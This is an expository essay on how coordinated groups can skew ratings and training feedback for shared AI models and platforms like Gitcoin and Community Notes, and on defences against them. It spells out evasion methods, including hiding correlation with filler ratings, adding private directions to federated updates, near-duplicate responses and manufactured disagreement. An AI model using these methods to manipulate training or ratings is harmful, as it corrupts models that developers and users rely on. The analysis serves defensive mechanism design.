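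Ratings on a scale behave differently from yes-or-no votes. Suppose a platform adopts a change unless somebody vetoes it, and each of 100,000 honest people independently has a one in 100,000 chance of vetoing. The change passes about 37 percent of the time. One person can block it, but even 1,000 people acting together can barely raise its chance of passing, because any of the other 99,000 may still veto it. In 2004 Friedgut conjectured that some small coalition can always force at least one of the two outcomes.

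Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026), in *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, proved the conjecture with a coalition on the order of n/√(log n), however many values each person can choose from. Friedgut then published a simpler proof that reduces the coalition to the order of n/log n. ChatGPT-6 Astra had produced that proof from two short suggestions. Filmus, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2019), in *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions*, had already obtained a similar result for yes-or-no votes that lean one way. The theorems are a warning mainly about decisions that could go either way, because a coalition doesn't need to force an answer that honest opinion already makes nearly certain.

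A designer can protect one answer by requiring a larger lead to overturn it. Suppose a change to the model needs a lead of 2,000 votes among 100,000 people. If honest opinion is evenly divided, a coalition that adds 1,000 votes succeeds less than 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under majority rule. However, a change with the honest support of 51 percent passes only about half the time, and a small group opposed to it can block it more easily.

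## Methods that give less weight to input that agrees too closely

Means, medians and majority votes count each contributor in full, whether contributors decided independently or followed one plan. A correlation discount gives less total weight to contributors whose input is unusually similar. It can weaken a campaign of real people, who would pass any identity check, but only if their agreement shows up in the data.

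### How many independent people a group is worth

Suppose people rate the accuracy of a response, and each rating is the true value plus an error. Independent errors partly cancel in the mean. Errors that people share, perhaps because they all read the same misleading article, don't cancel. If each error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the mean of n ratings is

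(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With independent errors it would be s²/n, so the n correlated ratings carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.05, 1,000 people count as about 20. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, and 100,000 people would also count as 20. A designer could apply the discount by giving each of the 1,000 a weight of 0.02. If ratings record what people want instead of what they know, a shared opinion is not an error, and discounting it becomes a question of fairness.

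To use the formula, the designer has to estimate r. The designer can subtract each response's mean rating, ideally calculated from trusted raters' ratings, from the individual ratings and correlate what remains. This is better than measuring raw agreement, because people also agree when a response is plainly good or bad.

Estimating the correlation between two people's ratings requires many responses that both have rated. With m responses in common, the estimate is typically off by about 1/√m, or 0.2 for 25 responses. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from zero would take about 1,600. Testing a group that the designer already suspects, such as 1,000 accounts opened in the same week, is much easier. If the correlation between members' ratings is 0.05, the group's mean differs from everyone else's by about seven times as much as it would with independent ratings, and a few dozen responses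 should be enough to detect that.

Searching for unknown groups is harder because there are so many pairs to compare. A pool of 100,000 contributors contains about five billion pairs. If each pair had 25 responses in common, roughly 4,000 pairs of strangers would show a correlation above 0.8 by chance.

A coalition can also hide by coordinating only on the topic it wants to influence. If its 1,000 members give identical ratings on that topic and rate everything else independently, their measured correlation is roughly the share of their ratings that concern it.

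| Share of ratings on the target topic | Measured r | What 1,000 members count as |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 500 |

Each member in the last row has to supply 999 ordinary ratings for every planned one, which is tedious for volunteers but easy for software. Measuring r only on the target topic would stop the ordinary ratings from hiding the coordination, but it would also give 1,000 honest people who rate that topic identically a combined weight of one vote.

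### Why quadratic funding rewards coordination

The most developed correlation discounts come from quadratic funding, in which a sponsor adds money to people's donations. If person i gives cᵢ to a project, the project's total funding is

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If one person gives $100, the project receives $100 and no match. If a hundred people give $1 each, it receives 100², or $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. The large match should offset free-riding, in which people who each gain a little from a shared project give less than it is worth to the whole group.

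Plain quadratic funding does the opposite of a correlation discount, because donors get a larger match when they back the same projects. Multiplying out the square gives a match of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for each pair of donors i and j, so the 4,950 pairs among 100 donors of $1 add $2 each. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, proves that the total match is largest when everyone divides their money among projects in the same proportions. For example, two people with $2 each get a $4 match if they back the same project and no match if they back different ones.

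People can exploit this with fake accounts, because splitting a donation evenly among k accounts multiplies the project's funding by k. Sponsors with limited budgets scale the payments down, but the incentive remains. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, a project receives a tenth of the formula's total. Someone who gives their own project $1 from each of 20 accounts spends $20 and gets back 0.1 × 20² = $40.

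Real people can do the same, though they have to trust one another. In another example from the same paper, 100 people give $1,000 each, their project receives $1 million, and each takes home $10,000. If one of them secretly gives nothing, that person's share falls only to $9,801, but they save $1,000 and so end up $801 better off. A cartel like this therefore needs a way to check who paid, unlike one person with 100 accounts.

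Even friends who don't coordinate can distort the result. The proof that quadratic funding gives each project the right amount assumes that donors care only about their own benefit. If Ann gives partly because a project helps Ben, and Ben also gives, the formula counts some of Ben's benefit twice. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that such sympathy leads to too much funding. In their example, one project helps two people, and another helps only one person, who has many friends who donate on their behalf. As the number of friends grows, the second project gets the whole budget.

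Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding for open-source software and other public goods, shows signs of coordination. Pasquini found that in two rounds in late 2020, at least 20 percent of the donations that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated, which could reflect trades or genuine mutual support. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer round managers, six of whom complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects.

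### Pairwise-bounded matching

One repair reduces the match for pairs of donors who often support the same projects. Buterin, in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, multiplies each pair's match by

M / (M + T),

where M is an amount that the designer sets and T is the sum of √(cᵢcⱼ) over all the projects that both people backed. Across all those projects, the pair's match comes to 2MT/(M + T), which is always less than 2M. A group of k people has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so it can never draw more than k(k − 1)M, however much its members give.

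If M is $10, two strangers who each give $1 to one common project have T = 1 and keep 91 percent of their usual match. If they give $1,000 each, they keep about 1 percent. But the limit grows with the square of the number of accounts, so a group still gains by splitting its money among more of them. This table shows a group putting $2,000 into one project in three ways.

| How the group gives $2,000 | Plain match | Pairwise-bounded match |
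|---|---|---|
| 2 accounts, $1,000 each | $2,000 | $20 |
| 20 accounts, $100 each | $38,000 | $3,455 |
| 2,000 accounts, $1 each | $3,998,000 | $3,634,545 |

These are the amounts before the sponsor scales them to the budget. The rule almost eliminates the match for two rich conspirators but removes only 9 percent of it for 2,000 small accounts. It therefore suits platforms where accounts are hard to get. Buterin suggests setting a lower M for accounts with weaker proof that they belong to a unique person. The designer can also lower M for all accounts, but this reduces the match for honest donors who have projects in common.

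A group can hide its agreement by never backing the same project twice with the same pair of accounts, which keeps T small. In the discussion below Buterin's post, one reader described a subtler method, in which two conspirators each persuade strangers to support a different fake project and never donate to the same one themselves. Buterin agreed that this was a risk and doubted that any funding rule could distinguish a real public good from a fake one that had fooled the same number of people.

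Another reader proposed applying the same idea to votes by giving less influence to people whose past votes were highly correlated. On a platform that collects ratings, T could measure how often two contributors had rated the same responses the same way. Even with a limit on each pair, a campaign of thousands would keep most of its influence.

### Cluster matching

Cluster matching compares groups of donors instead of pairs of people. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that natural and planned coordination look the same mathematically. They conclude that a rule should handle both by giving more funding to projects with diverse supporters. This approach resembles bridging, which scores an item by the support it gets from people who usually disagree.

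The rule needs a list of groups and a weight for each person's membership in each group. A person's weights add up to 1. In the version that Miller, Weyl and Kanich describe, the calculation for each project goes as follows:

1. Take two groups, g and h, and leave out anybody who belongs to both.
2. Multiply each remaining donation from a member of g by that person's weight in g, and add up the results to get A. Do the same for h to get B.
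3. Add √(A × B) to the project's match.
4. Repeat for every ordered pair of groups, so that g with h and h with g both count.

If a project's donors all belong to the same group and no other, A or B is zero in every comparison, so the project gets no match. The next table shows what happens when 100 people give $1 each and each person belongs to only one group.

| How the 100 donors are grouped | Match before scaling |
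|---|---|
| All in one group | $0 |
| 99 in one group and 1 in another | $20 |
| Two groups of 50 | $100 |
| Ten groups of 10 | $900 |
| Everyone in a separate group | $9,900 |

The last row is ordinary quadratic funding. Splitting an account into identical copies gains nothing under the group-based formula, because the copies belong to the same groups and their donations add up to the same total.

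How well this works depends on how the platform defines the groups. Gitcoin first looked at public records of events that donors had attended and organizations they had joined, but only about 20 percent of donors had any. It then tried grouping people who had donated to exactly the same set of projects. This was easy to defeat, because colluders could each give most of their money to the same project and tiny amounts to a different set of others. With 20 projects, more than 500,000 different sets include the shared project, so that many accounts could collude without any two being grouped together.

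Gitcoin settled on one group for each project, made up of its donors. Someone who gives $9 to one project and $1 to another has a weight of 0.9 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. If a hundred colluders each give $1 to their own project and nothing to any other, they all belong to one group and get no match. If each also gives ten cents to a different outside project, each has a weight of 1/11 in a separate group, and their project's match rises to $900. That is far less than the $9,900 from the plain formula, but the extra donations cost only $10 in total. If there were only ten outside projects to choose from, the match would be about $82.

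No matching rule can prevent every gain from splitting donations across accounts. *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, a post on Gitcoin's forum by Joel_m and umarkhaneth, uses the example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who the platform can't be sure aren't two accounts of one person, Charlie. If splitting must never increase the match, Alice and Bob's donations can't attract more matching funds than Charlie would get by making both from one account. The same reasoning lets the platform merge donors two at a time until only one is left. A single donor gets no match, so a rule completely safe from splitting would match nothing and amount to ordinary donation.

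### What happened in Gitcoin's rounds

An earlier version of cluster matching had a stronger guarantee that if a whole group quadrupled its donations, its match would only double, rather than quadruple as it would under plain quadratic funding. It compared groups in pairs and took an extra square root of a donation whenever its donor had links to the other group in the pair. At Gitcoin, groups overlapped so much that nearly every donation got the extra root, and projects ended up with very similar amounts. The designers gave up the guarantee to get results that users would accept.

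Measuring links between donors requires judgement. Gitcoin's *Updates to Cluster Mapping / Matching!* describes a random walk that starts at one donor, moves to a group the donor belongs to, then to another member of that group, and then to one of that member's groups. The donor's similarity to a given group is the chance that the walk ends there. The walk is more likely to follow stronger memberships, so heavy donors to the same project count as closely linked.

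Joel_m and umarkhaneth tested this version on data from a round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the ten largest donors into as many as 100 accounts each without adding any money. Even in the worst case, 1,000 new accounts raised a project's share of the matching money by only 0.2 percentage points. They tried several ways of creating the accounts but warned that attackers might find better ones. An attacker who also spread small donations around would be a harder test.

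On real donations, the method allocated about $180,000 of matching money differently from plain quadratic funding. The money tended to move from projects that a team member had rated less legitimate to projects rated more legitimate. This is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because the ratings were rough impressions and nobody had a list of which accounts were fake.

Gitcoin used cluster matching in its twentieth funding round in 2024, with a $1 million pool for open-source projects. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* reports that a separate detection model excluded 42 percent of wallets, so the outcome doesn't show what cluster matching did by itself. Several teams complained, including one that said it had the most donors in its category, 689, but came second in matching. Another ranked 20th by donors and 46th by matching. A designer of the method replied that it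 favours people who donate to more than one project, so newcomers whom a team recruits just to support it may add little to its matching funds. This works against a hired crowd, but the method can't distinguish that crowd from honest newcomers who care about only one project.

According to Miller, Weyl and Kanich, one of whom worked part-time at Gitcoin, 32 of the 38 rounds after late 2023 used cluster matching or a blend of it and the plain formula. These rounds gave away about $4 million. All eight round managers they interviewed thought cluster matching distributed money better. One objected that people lost influence when they had independently reached the same view of which projects were good. Half the managers worried that the method gave people less reason to take part.

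### Penrose's square-root rule

The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a simpler discount in 1946 for councils in which each delegate votes on behalf of a bloc, such as a country. Suppose each bloc decides by majority vote and its n members are equally likely to vote either way. The chance that one member's vote decides the bloc's position is about √(2/(πn)), so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To give people in large and small blocs equal influence, a bloc's weight should be proportional to √n. For example, a bloc of 10,000 people gets 100 votes and a bloc of 100 gets ten.

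For a shared model, the rule would treat people who always rate alike as a bloc. If 2,600 people out of 100,000 act together, they would count as 51 people. The formula for independent information would give them even less weight, counting people in perfect agreement as one person.

Cluster matching can produce the same weights. Miller, Weyl and Kanich suggest adapting it to voting by taking the square root of a project's total funding. If n people give one credit each and all belong to one group, there is no match, so the total is n and they count as √n votes.

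Under a square-root rule, a bloc gains weight by appearing to be several smaller ones. If 10,000 people pass as 100 separate blocs of 100, each bloc gets ten votes, so together they get 1,000 instead of the 100 they would get as one bloc. In general, passing as m equal blocs multiplies the group's weight by √m. The argument for a square root also assumes that a bloc's members are evenly divided. If they mostly agree before they vote, the bloc's majority grows in proportion to its size rather than to the square root of its size.

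### Similar updates in distributed training

In federated learning, the server can compare the changes that people's devices propose to the model. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh introduced a method called FoolsGold for this in 2018. It assumes that honest people have varied data, so their updates point in different directions, while Sybil accounts with one goal send similar updates. In each round, the server does the following:

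1. It adds up all the updates that each contributor has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every two totals. This is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It lowers a contributor's weight according to their highest similarity to anyone else, with an adjustment to protect honest people who happen to resemble an attacker.
4. It multiplies each new update by its sender's weight before changing the model.

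Members of a coalition can lower their similarity by adding a different private direction to each update. If these directions are at right angles to one another and to the shared push, a similarity of ρ leaves √ρ of each update's length for the push. Suppose honest contributors often have a similarity of 0.1 and the server gives them full weight. A coalition that matches this level keeps 32 percent of its push. If the server clips each update to length C, 1,000 members can still push the model by 316C in total.

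The members have to keep the same private directions in every round. If they chose new ones each round, the private directions would partly cancel while the shared push built up, and after 100 rounds the similarity between members' totals would be about 0.92 instead of 0.1. This is why the server compares running totals.

Honest people can trigger the discount too. Two hospitals that train on the same public dataset would send nearly identical updates, and both could lose most of their weight. A rival who can see or guess someone's update could copy it to get that person discounted. A lone attacker with one account sends an update that resembles no one else's and keeps full weight, so the server still needs clipping. The server also has to see each person's updates separately, which rules out privacy systems that show it only their sum.

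### Near-duplicate responses

Giving less weight to similar contributors doesn't protect against someone who adds many similar responses for contributors to compare. Ordinary reward models rank responses by their Borda scores, so adding copies of one response can change the winner even if nobody's opinion changes.

Suppose annotators prefer response A to B 60 percent of the time, B to C 65 percent of the time, and are evenly split between A and C. A's average win rate against the other two responses is 55 percent, and B's is 52.5 percent. If someone adds a paraphrase of C that annotators treat just like C, A's average falls to 53.3 percent and B's rises to 56.7 percent, so B takes the lead. A company that wants B to win could add the paraphrase without creating any fake accounts.

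Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, fix this by giving similar responses less weight. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses. Its weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. During training, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that, with this weighting, adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes the scores, as long as people's preferences change gradually across the space.

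In one example, the space is a square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near copy of the third response, at (0.9, 1), gives the two a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the third had alone.

They also tested both methods on descriptions of Paris, using an OpenAI model to write the descriptions and simulate annotators with different tastes. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but the scores stayed roughly the same under the weighted method. The test used one prompt and no human annotators, so it doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

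Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how the designer represents responses and measures the distance between them. Someone could reword a response so that its point moves far away but its meaning stays the same. If the copy in the square landed at the empty corner, (0, 1), the two versions would have a combined weight of 0.5. The method also leaves the weight of contributors unchanged, so 1,000 people who favour the same response still count as 1,000.

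## Testing Community Notes against coordinated raters

Community Notes lets users on X write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate those notes. It is the best-documented system in public use that discounts one-sided support. Like a shared AI model, it has to deal with organized groups among the strangers whose ratings affect what everyone sees. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, so researchers can rerun the system and work out what a group could have changed. Attackers can do the same, which is one reason X couldn't simply add up votes, as one of the designers explains in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*.

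### How the score treats one-sided support

An early version displayed a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group could get any note displayed. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the bridging rule that replaced it. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the model predicts each one as

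general level + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software infers viewpoints from the ratings by finding the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings at once. Viewpoints are positions on a single line, which in practice mostly follows political leaning. Suppose the general level and each rater's leniency are both 0.17, and a note has a quality of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5. The model predicts a rating of 0.94 from a rater at 0.6, who is on the note's side, and 0.34 from a rater at −0.6.

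X gives a note helpful status and displays it when its quality term, which serves as its score, passes about 0.40. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2025 contributors had given 126.9 million ratings to 1.85 million notes. Only 7.9 percent of the notes had helpful status, and 88.1 percent were still waiting for more ratings or more agreement.

A one-sided group gains little because the software penalizes large values when it fits the numbers, and in the original version the penalty on quality is five times the penalty on viewpoint. When all of a note's supporters are on one side, attributing their support to a shared viewpoint adds a smaller penalty than attributing it to quality, so most of their support goes into the viewpoint term. The table applies the original penalties to a single note, with raters at viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5 and everything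 else held fixed.

| Ratings on the note | Share "helpful" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 from each side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.57 |
| 100 from one side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 from one side, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.28 |
| 10 "helpful" from one side, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 50% | 0.14 |
| 90 "helpful" from one side, 10 "not helpful" from the other | 90% | 0.19 |
| 95 from one side and 5 from the other, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.43 |

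Eighty extra supporters from one side raise the score only from 0.14 to 0.19, although the note would pass the old 84 percent rule. X has since changed how it scales the penalties. But with the same ratio between them, raters at 0.5 could not push the score above about 0.29 on their own, however many there were.

The discount depends on how far from the centre the model places the group. If the 1,000 supporters were at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the note would score 0.49 and pass. The model is therefore much better at discounting a coalition of committed partisans than a hired crowd whose earlier ratings show no strong leaning.

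Surveys suggest that the rule finds notes with broad appeal. In one wave, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by this kind of model were 41 percent less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84 percent rule, the figure was 22 percent. Republicans in particular found the model's choices more helpful. But the surveys tested notes from ordinary use, not notes that a campaign had tried to promote.

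### Manufactured disagreement

In the last row of the table, five supporters from the other side do more for the note than any number of extra supporters from the first. A coalition can exploit this because the model infers which side people are on only from their past ratings. Its members can build up rating histories that make them look like opponents of one another, then all support the same note, and the model counts their support as agreement across viewpoints.

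Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, tested this only in simulations. Their simulated accounts reached viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4, while real raters range from about −1 to 1. The team then estimated how many added ratings each recent note would need to rise above 0.40. The next table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten.

| Score before the attack | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
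|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure, up to 10.7 percent of below-median notes, applies if the coalition can imitate any viewpoint found among real raters. The figure is 7.0 percent if the coalition is limited to the range that the simulated accounts reached. Groups this small could not move notes that people had clearly rejected, and notes already close to the threshold were the easiest to move.

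The estimated cost is about $30.50 a note. Ten accounts need ten verified phone numbers at $3 a month each, and the labor for ten ratings costs 50 cents. The estimate includes only one month of phone service, but accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate, and keeping ten numbers for six months would cost $180. If X didn't notice, an operator who used the same ten accounts on 100 notes in a month would pay only 80 cents a note.

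These figures describe the core of the scoring model, without the other safeguards that X runs on top of it, so the $30.50 is best read as the price of defeating bridging alone. They also assume that nobody else rates the note during the attack. In practice, a displayed note attracts new ratings, and a poor one may soon lose its status. Both omissions make attacks look easier than they are. Other simplifications make attacks look harder, because the method for choosing ratings may not find the smallest number needed, and a more careful attacker could place accounts more precisely.

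### Finding raters who act together

As one safeguard, X looks for accounts whose ratings are more alike than chance would explain. It can drop the suspect ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and see which notes' scores change a lot. X extended this detection in May 2025, a change that BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) calls little-publicized. X said that unusually correlated ratings would no longer help notes reach helpful status. Social Media Today says this in effect counts them as coming from one user.

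This is the existing safeguard that most directly targets manufactured disagreement. The coalition's accounts may look like opponents overall, but they repeatedly support the same notes. The pattern becomes clearer each time the coalition reuses the accounts, so a coalition that acts only once leaves much less evidence.

X also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. If a note's score then falls too low, it has to gather more ratings before X displays it. This catches heavily reused accounts and also limits the influence that very active raters can have without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 percent of raters supplied about 80 percent of the 184 million ratings given by December 2025. When the researchers removed the ten most active people, out of about 1.3 million,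 and reran the scoring, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3 percent) lost their helpful status. The rerun allowed old notes to change status, which X normally prevents after two weeks, so the effect on the live site would be smaller.

Nothing suggests that those ten people were working together. Each account can rate a note only once, but someone who rates tens of thousands of notes still has a lot of influence. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person's activity counts.

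A third safeguard requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint line. It would stop the 1,000 supporters at 0.2 in the earlier example, because they are all on the same side. But it does little against a coalition that has already placed accounts on both sides.

### Ratings that the system asked for

All these attacks rely on raters choosing which notes to rate. X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed of notes that need ratings. After finding the weakness, Selvam and colleagues added a check that recalculates a note's score from these solicited ratings alone. Contributors can still rate any note they like, but if the recalculated score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't display the note, even if a coalition has raised its ordinary score.

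Suppose the system requests ratings on each note from a random 1 percent of contributors. An operator who needs ten ratings in that sample can't control which accounts are selected. With ten accounts, the operator has about a 10 percent chance of getting even one into the sample. Getting ten in on average takes 1,000 accounts, which at $3 each raises the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. Even then, the sample will include fewer than ten of the operator's accounts nearly half the time. Being 95 percent sure of at least ten would take nearly 1,600 accounts and cost about $4,700.

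Sampling barely burdens honest contributors, unlike a hundredfold rise in the price of an account. It also protects better as the platform grows. If the system always asks 1,000 people about a note and the number of contributors grows tenfold, an operator needs ten times as many accounts to have the same influence.

The main drawback of soliciting ratings is delay, because a note that appears after most people have read the post does little good. The sample also has to be hard to influence. If contributors can find a particular note by browsing a feed of notes that need ratings, a coalition can look for its target there, and the ratings no longer come from a random sample.

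### Campaigns to block a note

Bridging makes it easier for a group to keep a note off a post than to get one displayed, because requiring support from both sides gives each side something close to a veto. A thousand supporters from one side can't lift a note over the threshold for display. But a note with ten "helpful" ratings from each side, which scores 0.57 in the simple calculation used earlier, drops to 0.34 after ten "not helpful" ratings from one side, and X stops displaying it.

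Organized groups have tried to sway Community Notes ratings. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that reached "helpful" status about three hours after a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy appeared on X. The account behind the claim then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its channel on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note "not helpful". About 24 hours later, the note had lost its status. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that subscribers caused the change, since other people were also rating the note. But the campaign was conducted openly, without needing fake accounts or disguised viewpoints.

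In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated how large a coordinated group would have to be to block good notes. They ran X's open-source code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Because they had set each note's true quality, they could count the good notes that the system failed to publish. In the simulation, coordinated raters marked down every good note that leaned one way and rated everything else honestly.

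When coordinated raters made up about 20 percent of the total, the system published none of the good notes they targeted. Notes leaning the other way were unaffected. The share of coordinated raters needed depended on the behaviour of the honest raters. If honest raters were polarized, or preferred to rate notes from one particular side, as few as 5 percent of raters could suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes. In the most favourable case, suppressing that many took 19 percent.

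X's code includes a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the provisional result. The filter failed once there were enough coordinated raters to change the provisional results, because those raters then appeared reliable. Even when it still caught many coordinated raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

These percentages depend on several assumptions. Software generated the ratings and represented viewpoints on a single dimension, as the scoring model does. The coordinated raters always followed the plan and were spread at random across both sides, whereas the followers of a partisan channel would mostly be on one side. Even without an attack, the system left 30 to 40 percent of good notes unpublished, so coordination did not cause every missing note.

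On X, the 20 percent would be about 260,000 people, but that shouldn't be taken as the size of group a single note can withstand. The simulation spread coordinated raters across all the notes, and they supplied about 18 of the roughly 92 ratings on an average note. A campaign targeting only one such note could supply 18 ratings with 18 people, though it would have less effect on the filter and the rest of the model.

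The check against solicited ratings, as Selvam and colleagues describe it, can only stop a note from appearing, so it doesn't solve this problem. But if a note scores well among people the system asked to rate it and badly among people who chose to rate it on their own, a platform could also use the check to keep displaying the note while it collects more solicited ratings.

### Choosing who rates what in model feedback

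Bridging, unlike random assignment, needs rating histories, which makes it hard to apply directly to chatbot feedback. It requires enough ratings from each person to estimate their viewpoint, and enough people who have rated the same items. Wojcik and colleagues left out anyone with fewer than ten ratings and any note with fewer than five. Most chatbot users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally, on answers that nobody else has seen.

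In the earlier example, a campaign has 2,600 of a platform's 100,000 contributors. If people choose what to rate and only 200 honest people rate a response, the campaign can supply 93 percent of that response's ratings. If the system instead picks 200 raters at random, about five will belong to the campaign, and the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million. Random assignment stops the campaign's members from concentrating on responses with few ratings, though they still make up 2.6 percent of the platform's contributors.

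Samples shouldn't be too small. With five raters per response, the campaign would have a majority on about one response in 6,000, or hundreds of responses if the developer collects ratings on millions. The campaign's share of the ratings would also rise from 2.6 to 21 percent if its members always submitted ratings and only one honest person in ten did. Paying people to complete every assigned rating would help, as would checking whether some accounts submit ratings only on certain topics.

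Developers who use paid annotators can already decide which comparisons each annotator sees. Ordinary users rate answers to their own prompts, so the single user simulated by Hillel and colleagues could aim 200 ratings at one invented animal. To check such ratings without showing strangers conversations that may be private, a developer can write similar prompts, ask a random sample of contributors to rate the model's answers, and compare their ratings with the users' ratings.

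Suppose the mean rating for a certain kind of answer is 0.30 from users' clicks but 0.02 from 200 randomly chosen contributors. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the contributors' mean is typically off by about 0.035, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 0.28. The developer can leave those clicks out of training until it has more solicited ratings, without deciding whether the people who clicked were hired, organized or unusually keen. Smaller shifts are harder to detect. A shift of 0.03, the limit in the earlier example, would require about 2,500 solicited ratings for each kind of answer.

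## Deciding whether organized groups should count for less

Under random assignment, a group that makes up 5 percent of contributors supplies about 5 percent of the ratings. A correlation discount reduces the group's influence below that share. Whether that is justified depends on what the ratings are for and how the members came to agree.

### When ratings estimate a fact

The best argument for a discount comes from jury theorems, which describe how often a majority answers a factual question correctly. Condorcet published the first in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When 101 such voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 98 percent of the time.

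Copying undermines this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a model in which each of the other voters copies a single opinion leader's judgment with some probability. In this table, the leader and the voters are each right 60 percent of the time.

| Chance that a voter copies the leader | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 10,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
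| 0% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 30% | 62% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

When the leader is wrong, correct votes come only from voters who didn't copy the leader and judged correctly themselves. Once voters copy more than a sixth of the time, those correct votes make up less than half of the total, and a large electorate repeats the leader's mistakes.

A small bloc can make a much larger group less accurate. Suppose 95,000 people judge independently whether a response is accurate, and each is right 51 percent of the time. Their majority is almost always right, with an average lead of 1,900 votes. Now add 5,000 people who all follow an organizer who is right 60 percent of the time. The bloc outweighs that lead, so the result is right only when the organizer is. Under Penrose's square-root rule, the bloc would have 71 votes and could do almost no harm.

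But the same discount is a mistake if the bloc knows more than everyone else. Suppose the 95,000 are only guessing, while the 5,000 belong to a patients' group whose shared view is right 90 percent of the time. The result is then right 90 percent of the time if the group's votes count in full, but only about 57 percent of the time if they count as 71 votes.

A designer therefore needs to know how accurate a group is as well as how closely its members agree. When a question has two equally likely answers and the judges are independent, the best weight for a judge who is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). If the designer treats the bloc as a single judge, an organizer who is right 60 percent of the time deserves the weight of about ten people who are right 51 percent of the time, and one who is right 90 percent of the time deserves the weight of about 55 such people.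 Both figures are far below 5,000. A developer can estimate accuracy by mixing in questions with known answers.

Agreement can also result from discussion, which makes votes less independent but usually makes people better informed. If eleven people vote independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If they talk first, vote unanimously and are right 80 percent of the time, their votes are a better guide. A correlation discount would still count those votes as one person's opinion.

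Unorganized people have correlated opinions too. If the news sources they have in common are misleading on a fifth of questions, even millions of voters will tend to get those questions wrong. A designer who discounts a union for sharing sources but gives full weight to the audience of one television channel is applying the information argument inconsistently.

### When ratings express what people want

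Jury theorems assume that a question has a correct answer regardless of how people vote. That assumption makes sense for whether a medicine interacts with alcohol, but much less for how warmly a chatbot should talk about religion. If a change to the model would make 5,000 people worse off, each of their identical ratings reflects a separate loss, so none is redundant, even if one organizer asked for them all.

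Giving each person equal weight can let a majority impose a change that harms a minority more than it benefits everyone else. If a change takes 10 points from each of 5,000 people and gives 0.2 points to each of 95,000, it does more harm than good but easily wins a majority vote. Buterin and colleagues similarly criticize one-person-one-vote systems for not reflecting how much something matters to each person and for tending to suppress small organizations of great value. A discount on organized groups would further reduce the influence of a minority that organizes.

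Counting organized groups for less would also penalize people for joining them. Under the square-root rule, 100 patients who always rate alike have ten votes between them. One who left the group and rated a little differently might get back nearly a full vote. Freedom of association mainly protects people against governments, but the reason for it also applies here. People with little power individually often need to meet, compare experiences and agree on what to ask for. Religious communities and patients' groups may also agree without planning to, because their members have lived through similar things.

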